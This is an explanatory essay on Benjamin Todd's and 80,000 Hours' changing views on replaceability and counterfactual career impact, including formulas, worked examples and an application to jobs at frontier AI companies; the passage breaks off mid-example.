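# Benjamin Todd on replaceability and the counterfactual impact of a career

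## The early replaceability argument and Todd's 2015 retraction

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done similar work if a given person had not taken a job. It matters to people who choose a job partly for its effect on others, because taking the job may change very little if an equally able candidate would otherwise fill it. Benjamin Todd did much to popularise this argument in the early 2010s and later tried to dissuade people from the strong version of it.

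Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. According to a 2026 biography from the Hoover Institution, he ran the organisation for its first ten years and is now its president. Todd came across the idea of replaceability as a student at Oxford. In an oral history recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2022, he recalled hearing about it early on from the philosopher Toby Ord, his master's thesis supervisor. He thought the writer Brian Tomasik had already blogged about it by then. In February 2011, Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill gave a talk to 20 or 25 people on which careers do the most good, and 80,000 Hours grew out of it within the year.

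### Direct and counterfactual impact

A person's direct impact, which Todd also calls tangible impact, is the good or harm they visibly do in a job. Their counterfactual impact, which he also calls true impact, is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would happen if they didn't.

Todd withdrew the strong argument in a July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. In it, he gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, for a direct impact of 100 lives. If this surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have found another surgeon, and many of those patients would have lived anyway. If the replacement would have saved 90 of them (an invented number), the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is 10 lives.

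80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference* gives an older example. You come round after a car crash to find your mother badly hurt and the paramedics just arriving. You push them aside and give first aid yourself. She survives, but because you aren't an expert, you leave her with permanent spinal damage. The paramedics would have brought her to a full recovery. In later tellings, 80,000 Hours turned the mother into a stranger and the crash victim into an over-eager bystander. In both versions, the direct impact is a life saved, but the counterfactual impact is a spinal injury. Counterfactual impact can therefore be harmful, rather than just less good than the direct impact, as in the surgeon's case.

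### "Almost zero"

The crash page is unsigned and undated, and 80,000 Hours has since marked it as out of date. In 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, a post from March 2012, the writer credits the paramedic example to "Ben's excellent article". Two years later, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan named Ben Todd and Seb Farquhar as the people who had introduced the concept in blog posts. Todd therefore almost certainly wrote the crash page, and Farquhar probably wrote the March post. Todd remembers the team writing the whole website in one all-nighter in November 2011, so the page dates from the organisation's first few months.

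Todd's argument there runs roughly as follows.

1. To make a difference is to bring about good things that would not have happened otherwise.
2. The careers people normally think of as ethical (doctor, aid worker, campaigner) are extremely competitive.
3. So if you don't take such a job, someone else will.
4. Because the competition is so stiff, that person is likely to be almost as good at the job as you.
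5. The exception is someone with special talents, who stands where the paramedic stood at the crash. Most people don't.
6. So for most people the difference made by taking an "ethical" job is "almost zero", however much good they do directly.

The practical advice was to do something that would not have happened otherwise.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and Todd has never given it up. The problems come later in the argument. Stiff competition makes it likely that somebody will fill the post, which is premise 3, but it doesn't establish premise 4, because the best of a thousand applicants can still be far better than the second best. Todd gave no figures for how close runners-up usually come. He also didn't count what the runner-up would do if they didn't get the job.

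### The 2012 thesis

Todd took up that last omission in his master's thesis. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, starts from what he calls the Simple Analysis, on which the consequences of taking a job are the difference between what you would do in it and what your replacement would do. This is the reasoning of the crash page. (An AI wrote the abstract that accompanies the thesis in an online bibliography. It is a reasonable guide to the structure of the argument and a poor guide to how firmly Todd put any of it.)

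Todd objects that the Simple Analysis leaves out the Iteration Effect. Suppose Ana turns down a charity job and Bo gets it. Bo would otherwise have taught at a school, so Cass takes the teaching job, which leaves a vacancy at the shop where she would have worked. Because one decision moves a chain of people, Todd's Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effect at each step: Ana compared with Bo at the charity, plus Bo compared with Cass at the school, plus Cass compared with whoever replaces her at the shop, if anyone does.

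Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose Ana would do 100 units of good at the charity and Bo 90. At the school, Bo would do 40 and Cass 30. At the shop, Cass would do 10, and without her the post would stay empty. Under the Simple Analysis, the value of Ana taking the charity job is 10. Including the gains of 10 each at the school and the shop raises it to 30. Even that is incomplete, because Ana gives up whatever she would otherwise have done, which sets off a second chain whose effects have to be subtracted.

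Farquhar (if he wrote the March 2012 post) also knew about the chain. He mentioned that the displaced candidate pushes someone else out of a job "and the whole thing spirals down", but set this aside because he thought banking is so competitive that all these effects are small.

In the thesis, Todd also defended a bolder claim, the Dominance Thesis, which holds that the job-related consequences of a career decision are morally relevant and typically settle which option is ethically preferable. He considered two main objections. One is that there may be side constraints, meaning things a person must not do whatever the results. The other is that taking a dubious job signals to others that the job is fine. He replied that the consequences are often big enough to outweigh both. MacAskill (2014) took much the same position in a paper on replaceability, where he called making a difference "often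 the dominant consideration" in the ethics of career choice.

### Bankers and donations

80,000 Hours put the argument to two uses, and both involved banking.

The first was the case for earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate more. If a charity worker is replaceable, most of what they achieve would have happened anyway. A banker is replaceable too, but the next banker in line would almost certainly not give away half their salary. 80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) bases its case for what the organisation then called professional philanthropy on this contrast. It argues that lots of people want conventional ethical careers and will accept low wages to get them, while very few high earners donate a big fraction of their income. According to the March 2012 post, the top fifth of spenders, which includes almost all bankers, gave an average of about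 0.4% of their spending to charity, while the post's hypothetical altruist would give 50% of their income.

Earning to give was the part of the argument that the public heard. MacAskill had argued for it in the first half of the February 2011 talk. Todd's half covered research, policy and advocacy as options that might do even more good, but he later said that no one remembered it. In November 2011 the organisation took the banking story to the press, and MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. Todd remembers that the group's poster at the Oxford freshers' fair that autumn had a doctor, a banker and the question of who has more impact.

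The second use was a partial defence of harmful jobs. If someone else will do the damage anyway, a newcomer adds less damage than it seems. The March 2012 post applies this to investment banking, on the assumption that banking is "pretty bad". 80,000 Hours' *What's your true impact?* makes a similar case about Tish, who trades rice futures. She avoids trades that make prices more volatile, which a less scrupulous trader in her place would make, and gives away much of what she earns. The piece concludes that her true impact is positive even though her industry may harm the poor. The March post is more guarded. Its writer says that "there is still a harm" and that nobody should take such a job without something pretty good to do with it. Critics still objected, and one wrote in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* that the reasoning has "no moral limit to what it can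 justify".

### The July 2015 article

By 2015 Todd thought that people were often misusing the argument, and he described two ways they did so. Some people considering a job that others think harmful, in order to donate or build skills, told themselves that the direct harm didn't matter because someone else would cause it anyway. Others considering a job at a high-impact non-profit told themselves that they wouldn't achieve much there because someone else would get the job. Todd disagreed with both in most circumstances.

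His main reason is that the replaceability argument shows only that counterfactual impact is less than direct impact, not how much less. Ignoring direct impact would make sense only if the remainder were tiny, which the argument doesn't establish. Todd gives the example of a person whose true impact is 50% of the apparent amount. For the surgeon, that would still be 50 lives. Half of a large harm is also still a large harm, so the same correction applies to the would-be banker and the hesitant charity worker.

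Steps 1 to 3 of the crash page's six-step argument can all be true and its conclusion can still be badly off. The "almost zero" conclusion depends entirely on step 4 and on leaving out the rest of the chain, and Todd now said that it is very hard to know what would have happened if you hadn't taken a job. He gave several reasons to expect replacement to be partial, including that an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. For harmful jobs, he added moral reasons against relying on the argument at all.

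Todd suggested that people instead find out about their particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Failing that, he would rely on considerations that hold however replaceable people turn out to be: whether the organisation does high-impact work, whether the job builds career capital (the skills, connections and credentials that raise a person's later impact), and personal fit, which is how well someone would do the job compared with others who might do it. He noted that a person with good fit probably isn't especially replaceable anyway.

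Todd kept more of the old view than the article's title suggests. He still thought the surgeon example made a good argument, and that careers advice which looks only at direct impact is shallow at best. A job that does good directly could still have a true impact near zero, or below zero for someone who performs worse than the person they displaced. He also still thought replaceability supported earning to give, because if you donate 30% or more of your income, that money very likely wouldn't have gone to charity otherwise, while your direct work is at least somewhat replaceable. But he now called this a "relatively weak argument" and ranked others above it, such as that some people are unusually good at making money and that donations can move to whichever cause is most pressing at the time.

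Todd wrote that in its early days 80,000 Hours had on occasion presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability", citing "this post and some media appearances" as examples. The organisation had suggested that you could simply compare yourself with whoever would have taken the job instead, and that the remaining impact was typically near zero. It had used this reasoning as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd explained that people were focusing on direct impact, which was the wrong quantity, but the right one was hard to spell out in full. 80,000 Hours could therefore offer either a weaker idea that was sometimes more accurate or a stronger idea that sometimes misled. In hindsight, he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

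A second mistake was that the team knew people were misusing the argument and didn't correct them soon enough, in part because Todd wanted to publish a fuller analysis first and kept failing to get round to it. He worried that this had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours", and apologised on behalf of himself and his colleagues. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' own list of errors, similarly says "we may have encouraged some people to turn down jobs" that they should have accepted. Both describe a plausible effect, without a count or survey to support it.

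### Had 80,000 Hours always been unsure?

In the same article, Todd wrote that he and his colleagues had "always thought" the importance of replaceability was highly uncertain and varied from one situation to another, and he cited his 2012 thesis in support. This claim about their past views deserves some checking.

The thesis supports him only in part. The Iteration Effect means that comparing yourself with the runner-up is not enough, and that the answer depends on who moves where. That does look like uncertainty about how large the difference is. But the thesis appears to leave little doubt about whether that difference should decide the matter, since under the Dominance Thesis it usually does. The two views are consistent, but a reader who remembered only the second would have ended up close to the misuses that Todd later complained about.

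The crash page fits his claim less well. There Todd wrote that "most of us" make a difference of "almost zero", which is a general statement about the size of the effect. He made one exception, for special talent, and didn't suggest that the answer varies by employer or profession. If he was already unsure when he wrote the page, he didn't tell his readers.

Other early writing was more careful. In February 2012 the wording was that replaceability "often" counts against conventional ethical careers, and in March the basic argument was "only a rough sketch of the whole picture". Medicine is perhaps the most telling case, because it is the one job Todd held up in 2015 as properly analysed. In the post with the rice trader, 80,000 Hours put the counterfactual impact of an average British doctor at about 600 extra years of healthy life for patients, or roughly one life saved every three years.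 This is far below what a doctor seems to achieve at the bedside, but well above zero. Replaceability accounts for only part of the drop. Diminishing returns also contribute, because thousands of doctors are already treating the most urgent patients.

By July 2014 the caution was explicit. Todd and MacAskill had asked O'Keeffe-O'Donovan how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters a profession. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan answered that no single number fits all industries, but tentatively put the figure higher for the charity sector than for banking. This sits awkwardly with the earlier claim that charity jobs were the replaceable ones.

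So Todd may well have "always thought" this, but not everything 80,000 Hours published reflected it. He more or less concedes this a paragraph later, when he admits to the misleadingly simple view. In the 2022 oral history, he blamed the similar trouble over earning to give on an audience that remembers only the simplest version of a message, and said the actual message "was always more nuanced". That explanation doesn't fit replaceability well, because the simplest version was on the organisation's own website and Todd had very probably written it.

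### Neglected work

80,000 Hours returned to the subject in 2021 with *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. The article is unsigned and refers to Todd in the third person, so it is best read as the organisation's view rather than Todd's own. It uses the paramedics example again and still judges impact against what would have happened otherwise, but it does not claim that most people in ethical jobs make almost no difference. Its main lesson is now to favour neglected problems, careers and strategies, because in a crowded area someone else is more likely to have done the same thing soon afterwards.

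80,000 Hours had already taught this lesson in February 2012, when it told readers to look for "neglected activities" and pointed to the neglected tropical diseases, where drug companies gave the treatments away and distributing them cost about 50p per person per year. On the crash page, Todd first asked who would get a particular job if you didn't, which depends on an applicant you will never meet. The later approach starts with how many people already work on a problem, and you can find that out.

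The 2021 article also applies the idea to charity fundraising. Total charitable giving stays roughly constant as a share of GDP, so £1,000 raised for one charity most likely comes out of another's income eventually. The fundraiser does good only if their charity is the more cost-effective of the two. Someone in a crowded profession can become less replaceable by using the position in an unusual way. For example, a journalist might spend a tenth of their time on important topics that nobody else in the post would have covered.

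Taking a job can be worthwhile even if you would do it no better than your replacement, because it can free that person to do something else. On the Simple Analysis, this choice is worth nothing.

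## How Todd estimates replaceability

For years Todd had rough notes on how to analyse replaceability but never got them into a publishable state. He finally talked through them in a podcast interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and then do it.) Todd was then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, but his colleague Robert Wiblin warned listeners in the introduction not to take Todd's remarks as the organisation's official positions.

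Todd measures replaceability with a "replaceability factor", which is counterfactual impact divided by direct impact. A doctor who saves 100 lives directly but only 10 counterfactually has a factor of 10%. A factor of 100% means that you aren't replaceable at all, and 0% means that you are fully replaceable. The interviewer, Arden Koehler, found it confusing that a lower factor means higher replaceability, and Todd agreed that it was. He defines the factor this way so that you can multiply direct impact by it to get counterfactual impact.

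He estimates the factor from four considerations: diminishing returns, supply and demand, differences in performance that pay doesn't reflect, and spillovers.

### Diminishing returns

Todd imagines that the UK has 100,000 doctors and you become one more. Your contribution is what the health service can do with 100,001 doctors that it couldn't do with 100,000. This may be minor even if you spend your days performing life-saving surgery.

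Gregory Lewis, a doctor who analysed his profession in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, writes that he left no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service when he gave up clinical work. The remaining doctors took over the most important work he would have done and dropped their own least important tasks.

Todd expects returns to fall most steeply in large, established fields. In a small startup they may even rise for a while, because an extra person lets everyone specialise.

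### Supply and demand

Todd thinks that in an ordinary labour market, your becoming a doctor raises the number of doctors hospitals employ, though by less than one. One more willing doctor pushes salaries down very slightly, so hospitals hire slightly more doctors, but the lower pay also puts a few people off the profession. The crude replaceability argument instead treats the number of doctors as fixed.

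How much less depends on two elasticities, which are the percentages by which the number of workers demanded and the number supplied change when the wage changes by 1%. In a profession of *N* people, let *D* be the elasticity of employers' demand for workers and *S* the elasticity of supply, both in absolute values.

1. You add one person to the supply at any given wage.
2. The wage falls by a small fraction, *x*.
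3. Employers create *D* × *N* × *x* extra jobs.
4. *S* × *N* × *x* other workers leave, or decide not to enter.
5. The market settles when the extra jobs equal you minus the leavers: *DNx* = 1 − *SNx*.
6. So *Nx* = 1/(*D* + *S*), and the number of extra workers is ***D*/(*D* + *S*)**.

The programmer Ben Kuhn gives the same fraction in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, though he describes it as the applicants' share of the gains. If the two elasticities are equal, you add half a worker. For example, in a profession of 10,000 people where both elasticities are 1, your arrival lowers the wage by 0.005%, so employers create half a job and half a person leaves.

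In the 2014 analysis for 80,000 Hours, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that if 1,000 extra workers would change the number of jobs, one extra worker has a thousandth of that effect on average, because any one of them might be the one who leads an employer to hire. This average can hold even though no employer creates half a job or notices a wage change of 0.005%.

Todd guesses that the correction for supply and demand is 0.5 on average, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". In an earlier comment on Kuhn's post, Todd had given a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The range is easier to defend than the average, because economists have few estimates for particular industries. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to its wages, with estimated elasticities of 1.3 to 3.8 in one and 0.1 in the other. Neither study measures what happens when one more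 person becomes a nurse. But if supply to a whole profession were that uncertain, and the demand elasticity were 1, the formula would give anything from 0.21 to 0.91 extra workers.

It's easier to say which jobs lie near the extremes. Todd's example of a factor near 0 is the barrister, a British lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court. He believes the profession has a fixed number of places and that its pay and conditions attract far more people than it can take. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan attributes the limit to the number of training places, so the estimate depends on whether you count before or after training. Because training places are limited, entering medical school adds close to zero doctors, but a qualified doctor who stays in medicine adds about half a doctor.

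Threshold hiring is at the other extreme. Todd imagines a startup that has 50 employees and could eventually have 1,000. It hires anyone above its quality bar, as fast as its managers can handle, so each good applicant who joins adds nearly one full worker to the company and displaces nobody. This ends when the company reaches its natural size, but that may take longer than most people stay in a job.

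Kuhn says that Jane Street, a trading firm, hires every good applicant. In a comment on his post, Paul Christiano, now best known as an AI safety researcher, doubted that this makes its staff irreplaceable. The firm has to set its bar somewhere, and Christiano expects the bar to rise gradually if more good people enter finance, so that someone misses out later. This doesn't refute Todd's claim, which he limits to fields still growing towards equilibrium. But an employer's policy of hiring every good applicant isn't enough to put your factor at 1.

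Most jobs fall in between. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan tentatively puts banking and consultancy below 0.5, because people in those jobs can easily move to similar ones when pay drops, and charities between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to work for a charity tend to stay.

### Is the runner-up nearly as good?

The formula treats all workers as equally able. Todd's third consideration corrects for this where pay doesn't reflect performance. If a surgeon who is 20% better than her colleagues could charge 20% more, the hospital would have less to spend on other staff, and much of the benefit would disappear. But senior doctors in the UK are mostly on a standard salary, so the hospital gets the extra 20% for free.

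Differences in ability matter most when somebody else would certainly fill the post, because your advantage over that person is then most of what you add. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Wiblin simulated applicants and found that the gap between the best and the second best depends on how ability varies. Many readers of 80,000 Hours had assumed that the gap must be small if hundreds of people apply.

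The readers are right if ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does. The gap between the top two candidates then shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). If ability instead follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, most people are bunched together and a few are far ahead. A larger pool is more likely to contain one of those few, and in Wiblin's simulation the gap between the top two grew as the pool grew. He concluded that a more competitive round can make the top candidate *less* replaceable.

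I think the arithmetic needs one qualification here: Wiblin measured the gap in absolute terms, whereas Todd's factor is a ratio.

If output follows a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten applicants typically produces about 4.7 times as much as a median person, and the runner-up 2.7 times as much. With 100 applicants, the figures are about 12.3 and 8.6. The gap nearly doubles, but the runner-up's output rises from 58% of the best applicant's to 70%. An employer therefore loses more by missing the best applicant in the larger round, even though that applicant is slightly more replaceable by Todd's measure.

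Wiblin was unsure which distribution real applicants follow, and he had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. People who would be terrible at a job or are far too good for it rarely apply. Employers also misjudge applicants, which shrinks the real gap between their first and second choices. A commenter on the online post *How much does performance differ between people* adds that a log-normal distribution with low variance is practically indistinguishable from a normal one, so we learn little from the name of the distribution alone.

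The argument also applies only to the very top of the list. In Wiblin's log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. So when an organisation hires ten people at once, the last person hired is much easier to replace than someone hired for a single post.

In 2020, Todd drew on Wiblin's argument and his own impression of hiring rounds. He said it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replacement would at worst halve their impact. Later survey evidence suggests a smaller gap. For its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities questioned 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. On average, they valued a junior hire at $272,222 over leaving the role empty, and their first choice at $88,737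 over their second. For senior hires, the figures were $1,450,000 and $455,278. So the runner-up would provide roughly two thirds of the value, and Todd's worst case would reduce the top candidate's impact to about a third instead of a half. However, these figures are weak evidence because they are a few employers' guesses about their own candidates.

### Spillovers

Todd's last consideration is what the displaced candidate does instead. This matters most if they share your aims, and you can often ignore it if they only wanted the salary.

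An illustration with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. You would produce 100 units of good in a job. Without you, there is a probability of 0.8 that the employer would hire the runner-up, who would produce 50. If you take the job, that person produces 30 somewhere else. Your counterfactual impact is:

100 − (0.8 × 50) + (0.8 × 30) = 100 − 40 + 24 = **84**

The factor is 84%. If the employer would certainly hire the runner-up, who has nothing useful to do elsewhere, the probability becomes 1 and the outside value becomes 0, which leaves 100 − 50 + 0 = 50.

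Todd pointed out that replacement and spillovers partly balance. If nobody else would have done the job, you get the full 100. If an equally good person would certainly have done it, you have freed that person to work elsewhere, and if they do as much good there, you still get the full 100. The factor can even exceed 100% if the runner-up does more good elsewhere than they would have done in your job. (To compare two jobs, you would have to do this calculation for both.)

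### One life every ten years

In an EconTalk podcast recorded with the economist Russ Roberts in May 2026, Todd estimated that a typical UK doctor saves about one life for every ten years of work, or four over a 40-year career. 80,000 Hours' early figure was about one every three years. Todd said the new estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

He gave diminishing returns as perhaps the most important reason for the low number. He also mentioned that medical schools have a fixed number of places, so someone else will take yours if you don't. You still have some impact, because the school presumably thought you would make a better doctor.

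Lewis's calculation, which is separate from Todd's, shows how much each step matters. Dividing the benefits of British medicine by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives per career. But across countries, health barely improves with extra doctors once a country has as many as the UK. Going from 300 to 301 doctors per 100,000 people saves about five years of healthy life annually, or 200 years over a career, which is equivalent to seven lives. Adjusting for wealth and other influences on health roughly halves this, although the remaining association wasn't statistically significant. Lewis then divides by at least two because nurses and others share the credit, and by at least two again because of the fixed places, which leaves one or two lives.

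Diminishing returns therefore cut the estimate tenfold, while competition for places only halves it. Halving seems too small a cut, because if the number of places is fixed, an applicant adds no doctors, and their impact is only the difference between them and the best person the school rejected. Halving the estimate means assuming that the applicant would be twice as good a doctor as that person.

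### Is half a small correction?

Todd told Koehler that replaceability is "a relatively small correction". It might reduce your impact by 50%, but the other uncertainties in choosing a career are much larger. So, as in 2015, he would look first at the organisation, personal fit and career capital. More career capital is also obviously better, whereas estimating the effect of replaceability in a particular case takes a lot of work.

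This is good advice when the options have similar factors, because equal factors cancel out of the comparison. But a job with a factor of 0.9 has eighteen times the counterfactual impact of one at 0.05 if their direct impact is the same, and Todd's method allows for differences of that size. His figure of a half also leaves out diminishing returns, which accounted for most of the correction in the case of doctors. Todd could reply that he deals with those separately when he tells people to look for neglected problems and for fields that are short of their skills. In that case, the correction is small only for people who have already followed the rest of his advice.

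A harder objection is that you can know least about what the runner-up produces elsewhere (30 units in the illustration), and Todd offers no method for estimating it. With the other figures unchanged, raising that number from 0 to 50 raises your impact from 60 to 100. A commenter on the online post *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect* asked how a top candidate could know what other options the runner-up has, and usually they can't. The runner-up may also displace somebody in turn, which is the Iteration Effect from Todd's thesis. If half of those 30 units would have happened anyway, your impact falls from 84 to 72.

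Koehler raised a version of this in the interview. If the world has only 100 openings for very valuable work and you take the last one, the person you displaced has nowhere comparable to go. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, but said the other person could still earn to give, which sets a minimum for the spillover. That minimum may be very low compared with the value of the job they missed.

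You can avoid estimating every link in the chain by looking at where it ends. Imagine a field with ten equally important posts, whose holders produce 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 55 units. The best person leaves, and an outsider who would produce 50 gets the vacant post. The field loses 50 units, even though the best person was only 5 ahead of the next best. Comparing yourself with the runner-up can therefore badly understate your impact. This approach instead compares you with the person who only just gets into the field, much as baseball analysts count a player's wins above replacement. It is hard to decide where the field ends, though, and you still need to know what the person at the margin would do outside it.

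### Christiano's alternative

In rough draft notes, Christiano (2013) also starts from the marginal person but tries to avoid estimating replaceability at all. The notes compare working on a project yourself with earning money elsewhere and paying someone else to do it. Christiano asks whether you or the marginal hire has the comparative advantage in the project, meaning who produces more for each pound they could earn elsewhere.

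Suppose you would produce 100 units working on the project, or could earn £100,000 in another job and donate it. Alice would produce 60 units and leave her current job for £50,000. Your donation would pay for two people like Alice, who would produce 120 units, so earning and donating the money would be better. If Alice wanted £80,000, your donation would fund only 75 units, and doing the work yourself would be better.

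Christiano prefers this question because it is closer to one ordinary job-seekers already face. You can compare yourself with other people in the field, look at salaries and ask an employer what its marginal hire is like. He tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work. If you could earn a fortune in finance, an organisation doing direct work would probably have to pay a lot to hire someone equally able in your place. People who care about a project also tend to work harder on it in ways no manager can check.

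In practice this leads to something close to Todd's emphasis on personal fit. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd called another of Christiano's analyses the best attempt he knew of to model replaceability. But the simple version of Christiano's model leaves out any good that Alice was doing in her old job. If she was already working on something important, hiring her away causes a loss that her salary doesn't reflect, and you again have to estimate a spillover.

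## Jobs at AI companies and the claim that someone else would do the work

Suppose an engineer gets a job offer from a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models. She worries that making these models more powerful could cause a catastrophe. But so many people apply that if she turns the job down, the company will hire someone else who will do the work about as well. She concludes that joining adds no harm, and that the salary, the experience and any good she does with them are pure gain.

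The claim that someone else would do the work is also an old partial defence of working in banking, but the possible harm from AI is far larger. The defence holds only if the company would certainly fill the post, the replacement would be just as productive, and the person who would otherwise have got the job wouldn't do similar harm elsewhere.

### Half of a large harm

Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours dealt with jobs such as those in harmful parts of finance, but his replies to the claim that someone else would do the work also apply to jobs at AI companies. His first reply is that half of a large harm is still large. In the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, he added that you would have to estimate how much harm one more person in the job does. Koehler said you might be better at causing harm than the next person. This fits Todd's view that the top candidate usually outperforms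 the runner-up, which would increase the harm done in a harmful job just as it increases the good done at a charity.

An example with invented figures shows how large half of a large harm could be. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd guessed that between 100,000 and a million people work on making AI more capable. Suppose that their work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. That is 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), or 80 per worker if there are a million workers. With a replaceability factor of 0.5, joining them still adds 40 expected deaths. One more worker probably adds less than the average because of diminishing returns, but an engineer at a frontier company probably speeds up AI development more than most people in so broad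 a group.

Todd also thought that the harm could matter even if the factor were zero. Most non-consequentialist moral theories, which judge actions by more than their results, forbid harming someone who would be harmed anyway. His example is that it is still wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would. He thought that people who care only about results had further reasons to avoid harmful work, because it can damage their character and reputation or encourage others to do the same.

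The hitman example is less decisive for AI jobs than it seems, because the hitman who shoots first intends to kill a particular person, while the engineer slightly raises a risk to everybody, including herself, and hopes that nothing bad happens.

### MacAskill's petrochemical engineer

The best defence of harmful jobs relies on differences like these. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013; printed in 2014) argues that it is often ethically better to take a "morally controversial" job and donate the proceeds than to earn less in an innocuous one. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man and concentration camp guard, so Todd's example doesn't refute him directly.

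MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and donate much of her pay. If she declined, someone else would take the job and cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be released. Emissions harm everyone a little, so nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the supposed victims would all want her to take the job if you asked them. He compares this to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway. Williams told the story as part of an attack on utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably kill the one.

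Often a worker changes who gets hurt, as when a trader speculates on different commodities than her replacement would have. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable if the harm is a side effect she doesn't intend. If she does less harm than her replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than she does harm. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

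MacAskill also takes up Williams's objection from integrity. George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them and told that a keener scientist will take it if he refuses. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but replies that many young people have no deep commitment against the jobs open to them, and that others have commitments based on a mistake about what those jobs would achieve. This reply is little help to the engineer with the AI offer, because she already believes the work is dangerous.

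MacAskill's paper isn't about AI, but the risk of an AI catastrophe, like the risk from carbon emissions, falls on everyone. The moral question therefore depends largely on whether the engineer raises the total risk by joining an AI company. MacAskill assumes that Sophie's job doesn't raise total emissions, because her employer would otherwise hire someone who would emit at least as much. Todd's work on supply and demand is a reason to doubt this, since one more person willing to do a job usually means that somewhat more of the work gets done. The engineer is also unlikely to copy Schindler, because she would have to do her job badly on purpose without losing it.

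MacAskill later helped write a much more cautious piece for 80,000 Hours, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in June 2017 and revised since. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good and even if you expect that someone would replace you. To Todd's worries about character and reputation, it adds lost motivation and worse career prospects. It also warns that people tend to overestimate the benefits of such plans, especially when they gain personally. It still allows exceptions, such as Schindler's. As a rough guide, the benefits should be about 100 times the harms, or perhaps two to five times if the harm is only a side effect.

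Some jobs in finance come close to the stricter test. The article estimates that a typical finance worker does harm worth $42,000 to $70,000 a year, while donating $50,000 to an effective malaria charity does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, so the ratio of good to harm is over 50. Nobody has a comparable estimate for work that speeds up AI. The article estimates that the same donation saves about seven lives a year, so it would take nearly six years to make up for the 40 expected deaths in the illustration above, and more than five centuries to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. The job would easily pass the test for someone who thinks the danger from AI is a thousand times smaller, so the answer depends far more on that belief than on whether the replaceability factor is 0.5 or 0.2.

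### An offer as evidence

80,000 Hours answers the excuse that someone else would do the work, specifically for AI jobs, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by Arden Koehler and the organisation's team. They thank Todd only for feedback. They last revised the article substantially in August 2024 and have made small changes since, so its comparisons between companies are out of date, but its reasoning about replaceability is less dated.

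The review calls the argument not "that strong". A job offer is imperfect evidence that you would do the work better than the next person the company would hire, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. A larger supply of talent also means that more work gets done. Replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work yourself even if it would happen anyway.

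A job offer is weaker evidence that you are better than the next candidate if the company is hiring many people at once, since someone who only just got in can fairly say that the next candidate would have been about as good. But they can't conclude that joining makes no difference, because they don't know what that candidate will do instead.

High pay isn't much evidence against replaceability either, since barristers, Todd's example of people who are almost fully replaceable, are also well paid. AI companies differ in that they keep adding posts. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found a fast increase in openings for sales and similar jobs. A company growing like this is more like Todd's example of a startup that hires anyone above its bar. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Todd in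 May 2026, said that the companies were hiring a lot but that getting in was still very competitive, which is possible if the bar is high.

The main possible defence of the excuse that someone else would do the work is that the company is short of something other than people. If computing power limits how fast a company can train better models, another engineer adds less, just as another surgeon adds little to a hospital without enough operating theatres. She then does less harm because of diminishing returns, but this doesn't show that someone else would have taken her place.

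### Where the other engineer goes

The excuse also ignores what happens after the replacement is hired. Suppose the engineer with the offer, Dana, would do 10 units of harm by speeding up dangerous AI. If she declines, the company hires Eli, who would do 8. Comparing the two of them suggests that Dana adds only 10 − 8 = 2 units of harm.

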